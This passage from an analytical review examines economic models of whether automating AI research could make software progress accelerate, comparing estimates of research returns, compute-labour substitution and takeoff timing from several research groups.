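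Headcount is also a rough measure because it includes sales and product staff. If companies have hired these staff faster than researchers, research labour has grown more slowly than headcount, and r is higher than the headcount-based estimate.

Neither input covers the compute that runs AI systems as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues include this compute in their formula as a third input but found no data on its share of spending. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Research input has therefore probably grown faster in 2026 than before, though the share may still be small if it started very small. Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out of their calculation, partly because their output figure dates from 2024.

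### When compute stops growing

The estimate of 0.96 describes a company whose staff and compute both grow. In a software intelligence explosion, only research labour would grow, and the effect depends on how labour and compute combine. Ho and Whitfill start with the Cobb-Douglas form, a standard equation in economics:

E = K^γ · L^(1−γ)

E is research effort, K is compute for experiments, L is research labour and γ (gamma) is the compute elasticity, which the equation treats as constant. Doubling both inputs doubles effort. With γ at 0.67, doubling labour alone multiplies effort by 2^0.33, or about 1.26. A company can always make up for a lack of compute with extra labour, but it needs a lot of it.

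Under full automation, labour is proportional to A, so L = cA. The Jones equation becomes

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · K^(γλ) · (cA)^((1−γ)λ)

K is fixed, so growth accelerates if (1−γ)λ is greater than β. Dividing both by β gives the condition

(1 − γ) × r > 1

For OpenAI the left-hand side is 0.33 × 0.96, or about 0.3. The same threefold reduction lowers Ho and Whitfill's paper-based estimates from 1.26 to about 0.4 for computer vision and from 1.89 to about 0.6 for language models. With OpenAI's inputs, training efficiency would have to grow more than thirtyfold a year to reach the threshold, or φ for training efficiency would have to be above 3.

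This reduction accounts for much of the gap between optimistic and pessimistic readings of the same data. Chan and colleagues define r as the return to labour alone, which they say makes it lower than a return to all inputs. But they use Ho and Whitfill's paper-based estimates without reducing them, and discuss compute separately as a possible bottleneck. Their projection of a tenfold speed-up uses a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Multiplying λ by 0.33 gives 0.46, which is well below β, so progress would slow.

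The factor of three is uncertain. Ho and Whitfill describe compute's share of spending as a single snapshot that may change. If OpenAI misjudged how much compute it needed, the share reflects the value the company placed on compute, which may differ from the true value.

Software progress may also reduce the compute that each experiment needs. If a better training method halves it, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. K then effectively grows in proportion to A, just as labour does, and the condition returns to r > 1. This holds only if researchers can keep learning from experiments of a fixed size. If they have to test ideas on models close to the largest ones they train, and they use every efficiency gain to train more capable models, the number of useful experiments stays the same.

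### Whether labour can replace compute

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily AI companies can replace compute with labour. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a company raises its compute per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. This elasticity is 1 in the Cobb-Douglas form.

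If the elasticity is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes. Growing labour can then drive progress on fixed compute, and the usual condition, λ greater than β, applies. If the elasticity is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed stock of compute caps research effort however many AI researchers a company runs. Progress could then keep accelerating only if β were below 0, so that ideas got easier to find. In that case human researchers alone could have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

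Their 27 yearly observations cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek in various years between 2014 and 2024. They compared changes in compute per employee with changes in wages and the rental price of chips. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which suggests that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which they defined as its research compute divided by the compute it used for training. The elasticity fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

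A hypothetical example shows why the answer reverses. Over several years, a company's staff and wages stay the same, the price of compute falls to a tenth of what it was, and the compute used for its largest training run and for research each grows 100-fold.

| | Measured in compute | Measured in frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one unit | One tenth | 10 times as high |
| Units used | 100 times as many | The same number |
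| Elasticity of substitution | 2 | 0 |

If the input is measured in compute, its price fell to a tenth and the company bought 100 times as much, so its spending on compute rose tenfold. Companies do this when one input can replace another. But if the input is measured in frontier experiments, its price rose tenfold, because each experiment needed 100 times as much compute. The company kept running the same number of experiments instead of replacing them with staff, which suggests that it couldn't do without them.

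Some evidence favors the frontier version. If raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs should have left the elasticity roughly unchanged, but it fell from 2.58 to about zero. The result for raw compute is also less robust than Whitfill and Wu suggest. They describe all their checks as giving qualitatively similar results, but when they calculated the price of compute differently, the elasticity was 0.89, which is below 1 and so implies that the inputs are complements.

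However, the frontier version has worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant. The ratio is also in doubt. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. An incorrect ratio would not distort the elasticity if the true ratio were constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that their estimate could be badly wrong if it has changed.

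Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They suggest experiments that give research teams random amounts of labour and compute. As a cheaper alternative, companies could ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

Researchers also disagree about how well small experiments predict large ones. If they can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of the frontier size, they can run 1,000 times as many with the same compute. This fixed advantage raises the level of research effort but does not remove the bottleneck. To remove it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. Chan and colleagues think further research could plausibly improve these extrapolations. The work Josephson describes suggests a limit, because in that work the improvements that help most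 at scale need the most compute to find.

Even if labour and compute are complements, software progress could speed up considerably before limited compute stops the acceleration. In Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83 implies that an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would make progress about 30 times as fast. This ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity. If labour and compute start with equal weights and λ is 1, the maximum speed-up is 32-fold at an elasticity of 0.83 but only twofold at 0.5.

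### Spillovers, mismatched periods and rising compute

Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI compares the progress of language models in general with the effort of one company. OpenAI also draws on academic research, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Leaving this research out overstates input growth, which biases r downward. For example, if half of the relevant effort came from academia and grew by 0.3 log points a year, total input would grow by about 0.73 and r would be 1.5 instead of 0.96. The bias is smaller if academic ideas rarely work at the scale of frontier models, a possibility Ho and Whitfill raise.

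The input and output figures also cover different periods. The output growth of 1.1 log points agrees with the estimate for language models from 2012 to 2023, but the input figures start in late 2022. If software progress has sped up since then, r is again too low. Anson Ho's more recent best guess of tenfold progress a year would double r to 2.0. Comparing a recent rate of progress with the slower input growth of earlier years has the opposite effect and makes r too high.

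Rising compute biases r upward in two ways. An analyst who counts only staff as the input credits them with progress that came from running more experiments, which is why r in the table is 1.29 for staff alone. Larger training runs also raise the measured gains from scale-dependent improvements, and correcting the input does not remove this second bias.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. If compute is fixed at 100, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. An analyst who had watched quality and compute rise together would have seen no sign of this limit.

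These biases don't cancel in any predictable way. Spillovers and the mismatch in periods suggest that 0.96 is too low as an estimate of the return to all inputs, while the dependence on rising compute suggests that it is too high as an estimate of the return when hardware is fixed.

### Different kinds of research labour

If output grows faster than every input, r is above 1 whatever weights an analyst gives the inputs. This would be true of OpenAI if training efficiency has grown tenfold a year, because its staff grew 2.3-fold and its spending on compute 3.7-fold. In that case, r would be 2.7 with staff as the only input, 1.8 with compute as the only input, and between the two for any mixture.

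The weights matter again once compute is fixed. With γ at 0.67, the relevant figure is about 0.7. It is above 1 only if γ is below about 0.53. A forecaster could therefore accept the tenfold rate and still expect progress to slow.

A more basic difficulty is that r treats all research labour as one quantity. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 100 experiments a month, five of which lead to improvements. Ten times as many programmers could prepare 1,000 experiments, but the laboratory could still run only 100. If its researchers instead got better at choosing experiments, a skill often called research taste, and ten of the 100 led to improvements, progress would double on the same chips.

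Past headcounts combine programmers and people with good research taste, because companies hired them together. AI systems may not improve equally at programming and research taste. If they mainly add programming labour, compute could become a bottleneck sooner than the historical r implies. If their research taste comes to exceed that of the best humans, progress could accelerate even though labour and compute looked like complements in the past. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish separate headcounts for researchers and engineers, which would let analysts treat them as different inputs. Those headcounts would still not measure how much faster a laboratory progresses when its researchers have better taste.

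## Models that separate cheaper AI from more capable AI

Better software lets a laboratory that has automated its research run more AI researchers on the same chips, or run AI researchers that can do work the old ones could not. Chan and colleagues want one measure of software quality to cover both, but they find it unclear how that measure should weigh cheaper AI against more capable AI. For now, they assume that effective research labour is proportional to training efficiency, which sets the conversion exponent, φ, to 1, but they have no data to support this assumption.

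### Estimating the conversion exponent

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to work out φ in an online *Appendix* on how algorithmic improvement translates into research labour. A company can use new ideas to train a stronger model or to make an existing model cheaper to run. Greenblatt guesses that cutting costs is somewhat easier, so that the work needed to double training efficiency could instead cut running costs by a factor of 2^1.25, or about 2.4.

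Cheaper models are usually smaller, and smaller models are faster. He estimates that cutting the cost by a factor of b makes a model about b^(1/3) times as fast. The same chips can then run b^(2/3) times as many copies at the higher speed. Extra copies partly duplicate each other's work, so he raises their number to the power 0.7, whereas extra speed counts in full:

rise in labour = (b^(2/3))^0.7 × b^(1/3) = b^0.8

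With b equal to 2^1.25, research labour is multiplied by 2^(1.25 × 0.8), which is 2. Doubling training efficiency therefore doubles research labour, so φ is 1. Greenblatt calls the round number a coincidence. He raises his estimate to about 1.1 because a company could also put some effort into speed alone, or into getting more useful work out of each token.

The figure of 1.25 is the weakest part of this estimate. Greenblatt thinks anything from 0.5 to 2 is plausible, which would put φ between 0.4 and 1.6 before the final adjustment. His φ also includes a penalty for duplicated work, which the Jones equation puts in λ, so multiplying φ by an r estimated from plain headcounts would count the penalty twice. Greenblatt avoids this by applying the same power of 0.7 to the growth of human staff.

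His conclusion about takeoff depends heavily on φ. He estimates that training efficiency has recently grown about 3.5-fold a year, while hardware grew fourfold and effective labour 1.6-fold. He weights hardware at 0.4 and labour at 0.6 in research effort. His first calculation of r from these figures contained an error, which he accepted when another forum member pointed it out. The corrected value is about 1.5. If hardware is fixed, only the labour share counts, so progress accelerates if 0.6 × 1.5 × φ is above 1.

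| Basis for φ | φ | 0.6 × 1.5 × φ |
|---|---|---|
| Cost exponent of 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Cost exponent of 1.25 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| The same, with Greenblatt's adjustment | 1.1 | 0.99 |
| Cost exponent of 2 | 1.6 | 1.44 |
| Greenblatt's later estimate | 2.0 | 1.80 |

The result of 1.1 is almost exactly at the threshold. Greenblatt later moved to about 2 because Tom Davidson argued that better models are worth much more than cheaper ones. Davidson cites small machine-learning experiments in which a doubling of training efficiency was worth about 1.7 doublings of running efficiency, and studies of human productivity that suggest about 2.5. In earlier forecasts quoted in Greenblatt's *Appendix*, Davidson gave a software takeoff a 50% chance when counting only efficiency gains. Adding capability gains raised his estimate of r to about 3 and the probability of a takeoff to 85%, though other considerations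 then lowered that probability to 65%.

### A different line between efficiency and capability

Greenblatt's method still produces a single quantity of labour, so it assumes that enough copies of a weak AI can replace a strong one. Tadepalli rejects this assumption for research as a whole and measures efficiency and capability separately.

Tadepalli also defines capability in an unusual way, as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. He counts doing an old task more competently as an efficiency improvement, whereas Forethought counts it as a capability improvement. By his definitions, a new model that writes better code than the old one at the same cost is more efficient, and a model that can complete a month-long project the old one could not finish is more capable.

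Companies can often choose which kind of improvement to make. Forethought notes that a company can use a gain in training efficiency to make a cheaper model of the same quality, as OpenAI did when it moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo, or a better model at the same cost. The historical rates of the two kinds of progress therefore partly reflect what companies wanted to sell.

### Why research needs both

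In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks, and a laboratory needs all of them. Humans can do any task, but AI can do only a share α of them. The tasks are complements, so a surplus of one does not fully make up for a shortage of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how much a surplus helps. At σ = 0 it does not help at all, and Tadepalli's central value is 0.61.

Let L be the number of human researchers and X the amount of AI labour, measured in human researchers. If AI labour is plentiful enough to cover the tasks it can do, effective research effort is

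E = [α^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

If AI labour is scarcer than that, humans help with the automatable tasks too, and E is just L + X. For a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers, the formula gives these results:

| Tasks AI can do | AI labour | Effective research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 50% | 100,000 | 5,500 |
| 90% | 100,000 | 68,000 |

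When there is little AI labour, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 50% to 90% does not increase the total, because the same AI researchers are spread across more tasks. A hundredfold increase in AI labour less than triples the total if AI can do only half the tasks, because 1,000 humans still have to do the other half.

Research effort therefore has two ceilings. It cannot exceed the total supply of labour, L + X, and it cannot exceed what the laboratory could do if AI labour were unlimited:

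E ≤ L ÷ (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.61, each halving of the human-only share, 1−α, raises this limit 5.9-fold.

As AI technology advances, efficiency raises the labour ceiling and capability raises the human bottleneck. Research effort ends up following whichever rises more slowly. Suppose that E eventually grows in proportion to A^m, where A is the level of technology and m is the exponent of the slower ceiling. The Jones equation then gives

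growth rate of A ∝ A^(λm−β)

Progress accelerates only if λm is above β, so both ceilings have to rise fast enough. In terms of measurable growth rates, two returns have to be above 1:

efficiency return = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort

capability return = rate at which the human-only share shrinks ÷ ((1−σ) × growth of research effort)

Both returns are values of r, the number of times output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The efficiency return uses inference efficiency as the output, and the capability return uses the ceiling set by the human bottleneck. If one return is 3 and the other is 0.9, progress eventually slows.

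In this model, the human-only share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, so full automation never happens. Progress can still accelerate without limit if the share shrinks fast enough.

### From time horizons to a share of research work

Nobody outside the AI labs has a list showing which AI research tasks AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it published only the totals. Tadepalli therefore infers the share of tasks AI can do from METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time.

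He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. He also assumes that the distribution of research hours by task length has a Pareto tail, meaning that the share of hours in tasks longer than T falls in proportion to T^(−k). A higher k means that long tasks make up less of the work. He estimates from METR's timed tasks that k is 1.31.

Each doubling of the horizon then multiplies the human-only share by 2^(−1.31), or about 0.4, so it automates about 60% of the remaining work. If 40% of research hours were in tasks beyond the current horizon, one doubling would leave 16%, a second 6.5% and a third 2.6%.

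The horizon has grown by 1.93 log points a year since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software, so on fixed hardware the horizon would grow by 0.89 log points a year. Multiplying this by 1.31 gives the rate at which the human-only share shrinks, which is 1.16 log points a year, or about 69%. He measures research effort by the number of laboratory staff, which has grown by 0.86 log points a year. The capability return is then 1.16 ÷ (0.39 × 0.86), or about 3.45.

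The efficiency return is simpler. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows by 0.92 log points a year, and 0.92 ÷ 0.86 is 1.07.

### Results

Every input is uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of the six inputs from ranges that reflect the published evidence.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
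| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions hold in 49% of the draws. Only efficiency falls short in 37%, only capability in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, because efficiency has the lower return in 80% of draws.

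He also found that the rate of efficiency progress matters more than any other input. Learning its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while learning all five other inputs would remove only 24%. The remaining 31% depends on how the efficiency rate combines with the others. Both conditions hold in almost none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85% of the fastest fifth.

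Tadepalli concludes from this that a government that wanted to prevent an explosion could restrict efficiency progress. At his central estimate, it would have to lower the return by only about 6%. But the interval for that return runs from less than half the threshold to two and a half times it, so a regulator could not tell whether a 6% cut was unnecessary or far too small.

### How well the inputs hold up

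The estimate of k comes from 15 tasks. METR's suite has 96 tasks with usable human times, and Tadepalli fits the tail to those that took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours. The result changes a lot with the cut-off:

| Data and cut-off | Tasks above the cut-off | k | Remaining work automated by doubling the horizon | Capability return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR suite, 1 hour | 27 | 0.52 | 30% | 1.4 |
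| METR suite, 2 hours | 19 | 0.73 | 40% | 1.9 |
| METR suite, 4 hours | 15 | 1.31 | 60% | 3.45 |
| Open-source software issues, 4 hours | 21 | 1.87 | 73% | 4.9 |

A true Pareto tail would give roughly the same k at every cut-off. The steady rise in k suggests that the suite has too few long tasks. METR estimated that 31 of its tasks would take at least eight hours, but people have completed only five of them under timed conditions. In the open-source study, the organisers asked developers for issues that would take two hours or less. Missing long tasks make k too high, so the estimated capability return is probably too high as well. Both collections also reflect what researchers could conveniently test, and neither is a sample of the work at an AI laboratory.

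Still, one pessimistic input alone does not make capability the bottleneck. The capability return is 1.4 if only k is lowered, to 0.52, and about 1.35 if only σ is lowered, to 0. Making both changes reduces it to 0.5. Tadepalli took the σ value of 0.61 from the economic model *GATE* because there is no direct estimate.

The efficiency return has much less room for error. Tadepalli's rate of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates, and only the estimate from inference prices measures the efficiency his model requires. He gives that estimate half the weight and splits the rest equally among three estimates of training efficiency.

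| Efficiency estimate | Log points a year | Efficiency return |
|---|---|---|
| Inference prices, without hardware gains | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Training of language models | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Training of computer vision models | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Scale-independent inventions only | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| All four, Tadepalli's weights | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| All four, equal weights | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Equal weights alone move the result below the threshold. Leaving out the scale-independent estimate, which ignores the switch to Transformers, raises it to 1.26. The pooling also brings back part of the problem the model was meant to solve, because it uses training efficiency as a proxy for the cost of running AI.

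The simulation probably understates this uncertainty because it averages the margins of error of the four estimates but leaves out how much the estimates differ from one another. Tadepalli borrowed one of those margins from another study because the estimate's source reports none. The simulation's 95% range for efficiency growth is 0.42 to 2.02, but one of the estimates it averages is 0.09, far below that range.

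The model also leaves out compute for experiments. Tadepalli describes it as a theory of what AI labour could contribute, not a full account of compute. If experiment compute counts as research effort, that effort has grown by about 1.15 log points a year, which lowers the efficiency return to 0.80. If the stock of experiment compute stays fixed and labour makes up a third of research effort, as in the previous section's OpenAI estimate, the figure that has to exceed 1 is about 0.27.

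Other omissions work in the opposite direction. In the model, an AI that chose research directions better than any human would count only as more efficient at choosing, so enough cheap, mediocre choosers could replace it. Tadepalli accepts that his objection to the standard model therefore still applies within each task. He finds the assumption that quantity can replace quality easier to defend within a task than for research as a whole, but it leaves out a takeoff driven by superhuman research taste.

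### A chain of three responses

Cunningham and colleagues keep training efficiency as the output and place capability between it and research effort. They assume that better algorithms raise capability, that capability raises research effort, and that research effort improves the algorithms further. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to training efficiency) > 1

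Each response is the percentage rise that follows from a 1% rise in the quantity before it. The product of the last two plays the role of φ, but it describes current research, in which humans still do part of the work.

With their r of 1 and response of 6.5 for the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, one more index point has to raise research productivity by about 15% to meet the condition. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet it if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

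A year of software progress adds about 7 points to the index, so the required research effort roughly triples each year.

### The estimate of 9%

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the productivity gain per index point starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic engineers surveyed for the Claude Mythos Preview system card reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so each point corresponds to a productivity gain of about 9%.

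The product of the three terms is then about 0.56. A year of software progress would have raised research effort 1.9-fold, well short of the threefold rise required.

| Productivity gain over 16 points | Log points per index point | Product of the three terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 2-fold | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 4-fold | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| 12-fold | 0.16 | 1.0 |

The range from 1.4 to 2 comes from METR's 2026 survey of technical workers. Cunningham and colleagues think even Anthropic's fourfold figure is very likely too high, because the engineers were judging their own work. Engineering is also only part of research. If labour made up a third of research effort, quadrupling labour would raise total effort only 1.6-fold, and the product would be about 0.2.

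But the 9% is an average over more than a year in which AI became steadily more useful. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 of the 16 points and doubled again over the last four. The average would still be 9%, but each of the last four points would have raised productivity by 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to have risen, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

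### What the verdict owes to the index

If Epoch AI awarded half as many points for the same improvement, the threshold and the observed gain per point would both roughly double, so the scale of the index does not affect the conclusion. The conclusion does depend on measuring correctly how the index responds to compute. The value of 6.5 may be too high because it comes from comparing many different models, and newer models tend to have both more compute and better software. If the true figure were 5, the threshold would be about 20% and the product 0.43. Scale-dependent improvements could also distort the figure, because it assumes that software gains and extra compute affect the index equally.

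The choice of efficiency rate matters more than either of these. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain, from data that end in 2023, but they list Anson Ho's estimate of tenfold for the entire process of building a model. With research effort still tripling, the tenfold rate raises r to 2.1, lowers the threshold to about 7% per point and raises the product to about 1.2. The engineers' fourfold gain would then mean that the feedback loop had already crossed the threshold. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold by 2026, which would lower r.

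In a note about the paper, two of its authors at METR call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They are least certain about how capabilities affect the rate of algorithmic progress.

Another way to estimate that link, without surveying engineers about how productive they feel, is to multiply two quantities. The first is the value of better AI researchers relative to more of them, which Cunningham and colleagues put at 0.15 to 0.3. The second is the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, which is unknown. If that share were 10%, the product of the three terms would be 0.1 to 0.2. At the top of the range, the share would have to exceed about 50% before progress sustained its own acceleration. At the bottom, even a share of 100% would fall just short. Company accounts could therefore show the loop getting stronger as automation proceeds.

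### Narrow and broad capabilities

Only the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms belong in this feedback loop, but a general index such as Epoch AI's mixes them with broad ones. Cunningham and colleagues expect the narrow capabilities to include much of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers quickly.

Training efficiency could therefore accelerate while broad capabilities did not. Suppose that each time efficiency doubles, its growth rate rises by 7%, but its effect on broad capabilities weakens by 13%. Broad capabilities would then grow about 7% more slowly after each doubling (1.07 × 0.87 = 0.93). This could happen if better training methods were enough for superhuman algorithm design, but progress in medicine or management required data that companies lacked.

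The 15% threshold relies on the general index being a good guide to the narrow skills. If AI improves at algorithm design much faster than at the other things the index measures, each index point will come with a larger gain in research, and the historical 9% will be too low.

Acceleration can also stall within AI research itself. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that process's compute to almost nothing, the total falls only from 100 units to about 50. Progress speeds up while that process improves and then stops, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Some components also have hard limits. If low-level code already runs a chip at half its maximum speed, further work on that code can at most double the speed.

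### Why the verdicts differ

Tadepalli puts AI software just above the threshold, while Cunningham and colleagues put it well below. Much of the difference arises because they ask different questions.

| | Tadepalli | Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Efficiency on automated tasks, and the share of research AI can do | Training efficiency, converted through a capability index |
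| Stage of automation | Nearly complete | Partial, as in 2025 and 2026 |
| Growth of research effort | 0.86 log points a year | 1.10 log points a year |
| Central result | 1.07 | 0.56 |

Tadepalli's conditions describe where progress leads once AI does nearly all research, but his model gives much weaker feedback for a laboratory that still relies on people. If AI can do more tasks than it has labour to cover, research effort is the sum of human and AI labour, L + X. A 1% rise in AI labour then raises total effort by 1% multiplied by AI's share of the total. With an efficiency return of 1.07 and a third of the labour supplied by AI, the feedback is 1.07 × 1/3, or about 0.36. It passes 1 only when AI supplies more than about 93% of research labour. Progress could therefore accelerate later even if the feedback is too weak in 2026.

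The estimates also depend on the growth rate used for research effort. Tadepalli's efficiency return would be 0.84 with Cunningham and colleagues' growth rate of 1.10. Using Tadepalli's rate of 0.86 would raise Cunningham and colleagues' product to 0.72, which is still below the threshold. Tadepalli's conclusion is therefore more sensitive to the choice of growth rate than theirs.

The models also differ on whether one kind of progress can make up for a lack of the other. In Tadepalli's model, the smaller return always determines the outcome in the end. In an extension of their main model, Cunningham and colleagues treat training efficiency and inference efficiency as two separate lines of research that help each other, and add up the feedback from both. If the loop through capability had a strength of 0.7 and the loop through cheaper AI labour added 0.4, the total of 1.1 would be enough,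 though neither loop would be enough alone.

The available evidence suggests that the loop through cheaper AI labour is currently weak. In work that Cunningham and colleagues cite, METR let AI agents search for ways to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress had nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human experts kept finding improvements, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. This evidence is thin because the agents' results come from a single run. If the result holds more widely, halving the price of such agents would add little to research until they could find the harder improvements. Tadepalli's model predicts the same when capability is the bottleneck.

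## How the choice of metric changes takeoff forecasts

With the growth of research effort held fixed, r can range from 0.1 to 3 depending on the output metric. The table divides each of eight growth rates from the previous sections by 0.86 log points a year, Tadepalli's figure for staff growth at AI laboratories. The last column shows how long progress would take to become ten times as fast if AI systems took over all the research while hardware stayed fixed. It assumes that λ and φ are both 1 and that progress starts at its historical rate.

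| Output metric | Yearly gain | Log points | r | Time to a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency, scale-independent inventions only | 1.09-fold | 0.09 | 0.10 | Progress slows |
| Pretraining efficiency, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.41 | 0.47 | Progress slows |
| Time horizon, software's share only | 2.4-fold | 0.89 | 1.03 | 30 years |
| Pretraining efficiency, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.92 | 1.07 | 16 years |
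| Training efficiency at a fixed loss | 3-fold | 1.10 | 1.28 | 4 years |
| Inference efficiency, without hardware gains | 3.2-fold | 1.17 | 1.36 | 3 years |
| Training efficiency, entire process of building a model | 10-fold | 2.30 | 2.7 | 7 months |
| Raw price of a fixed level of performance | 13-fold | 2.56 | 3.0 | 6 months |

The times come from the Jones equation. Under full automation with λ at 1, the growth rate is proportional to A^(1−β), and its inverse falls by 1 − β every year. If g is the starting growth rate, a tenfold speed-up requires the inverse to fall from 1/g to 1/(10g). Since β is 1/r, or 0.86/g, this takes

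0.9 ÷ (g × (1 − β)) = 0.9 ÷ (g − 0.86) years

Small changes in g have a large effect on the result when g is close to 0.86. The time horizon and large-model pretraining rates differ by only 0.03 log points, but one gives 30 years and the other 16.

The table shows only how sensitive r is to the choice of output. Its eight rows cover different periods, so they are not competing best estimates of the same quantity. The staff figure starts in late 2022, the first row covers 2012 to 2023, and the inference figure covers April 2024 to November 2025. Tadepalli acknowledges this mismatch in his calculation. φ is also unlikely to be 1 in every row, and the raw price includes savings from cheaper chips that a laboratory with fixed hardware would not get.

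Growth in research effort is also uncertain, and Tadepalli allows for a range of 0.64 to 1.15 log points a year. Six of the eight metrics give an r above 1 at his central figure or at the low end of this range. Only three do at the high end, and one of those, inference efficiency, gives an r of only 1.02.

### A forecast built from adjustments

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, simulates what happens after AI fully automates AI research. Davidson and Houlden assume that a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Their estimate of r has a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress keeps accelerating after an initial jump.

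Some forecasters count software as having doubled when an improvement helps research as much as doubling the number of AI researchers would. This makes φ equal to 1 by definition, so the threshold of 1 applies directly. But nobody has measured software in this unit, so these forecasters start from the training efficiency of computer vision models and adjust it.

| Step | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
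| Starting estimate | Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Multiply by 2 | Better training makes AI researchers more capable | 2.8 |
| Multiply by 1.45 | Fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting also improve | 4 |
| Reduce by a quarter | Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/16 | Researchers no longer get new hardware scales with easy discoveries | 1.7 |
| Subtract 0.5 | Returns worsen by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

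The factor of 9/16 comes from the two published doubling times for computer vision, nine months and 16 months. Most of the other steps are judgements. The factor of 2, for example, is a compromise between Davidson's figures of 1.7 and 2.5 for the value of better models. This factor serves as φ for training efficiency, and the forecast depends heavily on it.

The next table changes only this factor. Like Forethought, it uses a log-uniform distribution for r, from a third of the median to three times the median.

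| Doublings of research labour per doubling of training efficiency | Median r | Range | Chance that r is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2–1.8 | 27% |
| 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.3–3.1 | 51% |
| 2 (Forethought) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 58% |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5–4.5 | 68% |

Chan and colleagues assume a factor of 1, which changes acceleration from likely to unlikely even though the historical record is the same.

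Forethought also gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would follow in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would. These are years at the recent pace of overall AI progress. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that pace to growing compute, so three years of overall progress from software alone equals six years of software progress at its recent pace.

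This part of the forecast depends less on r because much of the progress comes from the initial jump. Their median estimate is that full automation immediately makes software progress eight times as fast, with a range of 2 to 32. After an eightfold jump, software would still double about 12 times in the first year if r stayed at 0.6, compared with four times a year at the recent pace they assume.

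The size of the jump is also uncertain. In a survey that Forethought cites, five AI researchers' answers implied a 10-fold speed-up in software progress when they were asked for the total effect, and a 28-fold speed-up when they were asked about each source separately. Davidson and Houlden say they don't put much faith in their specific numbers.

### Timing the acceleration

The forecast by Chan and colleagues of a tenfold speed-up in about a year and a half uses a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The speed-up takes log₂(10) ÷ (1.40 − 1.01), or about 8.5 doublings of efficiency, which they round up to nine. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before, so the total is

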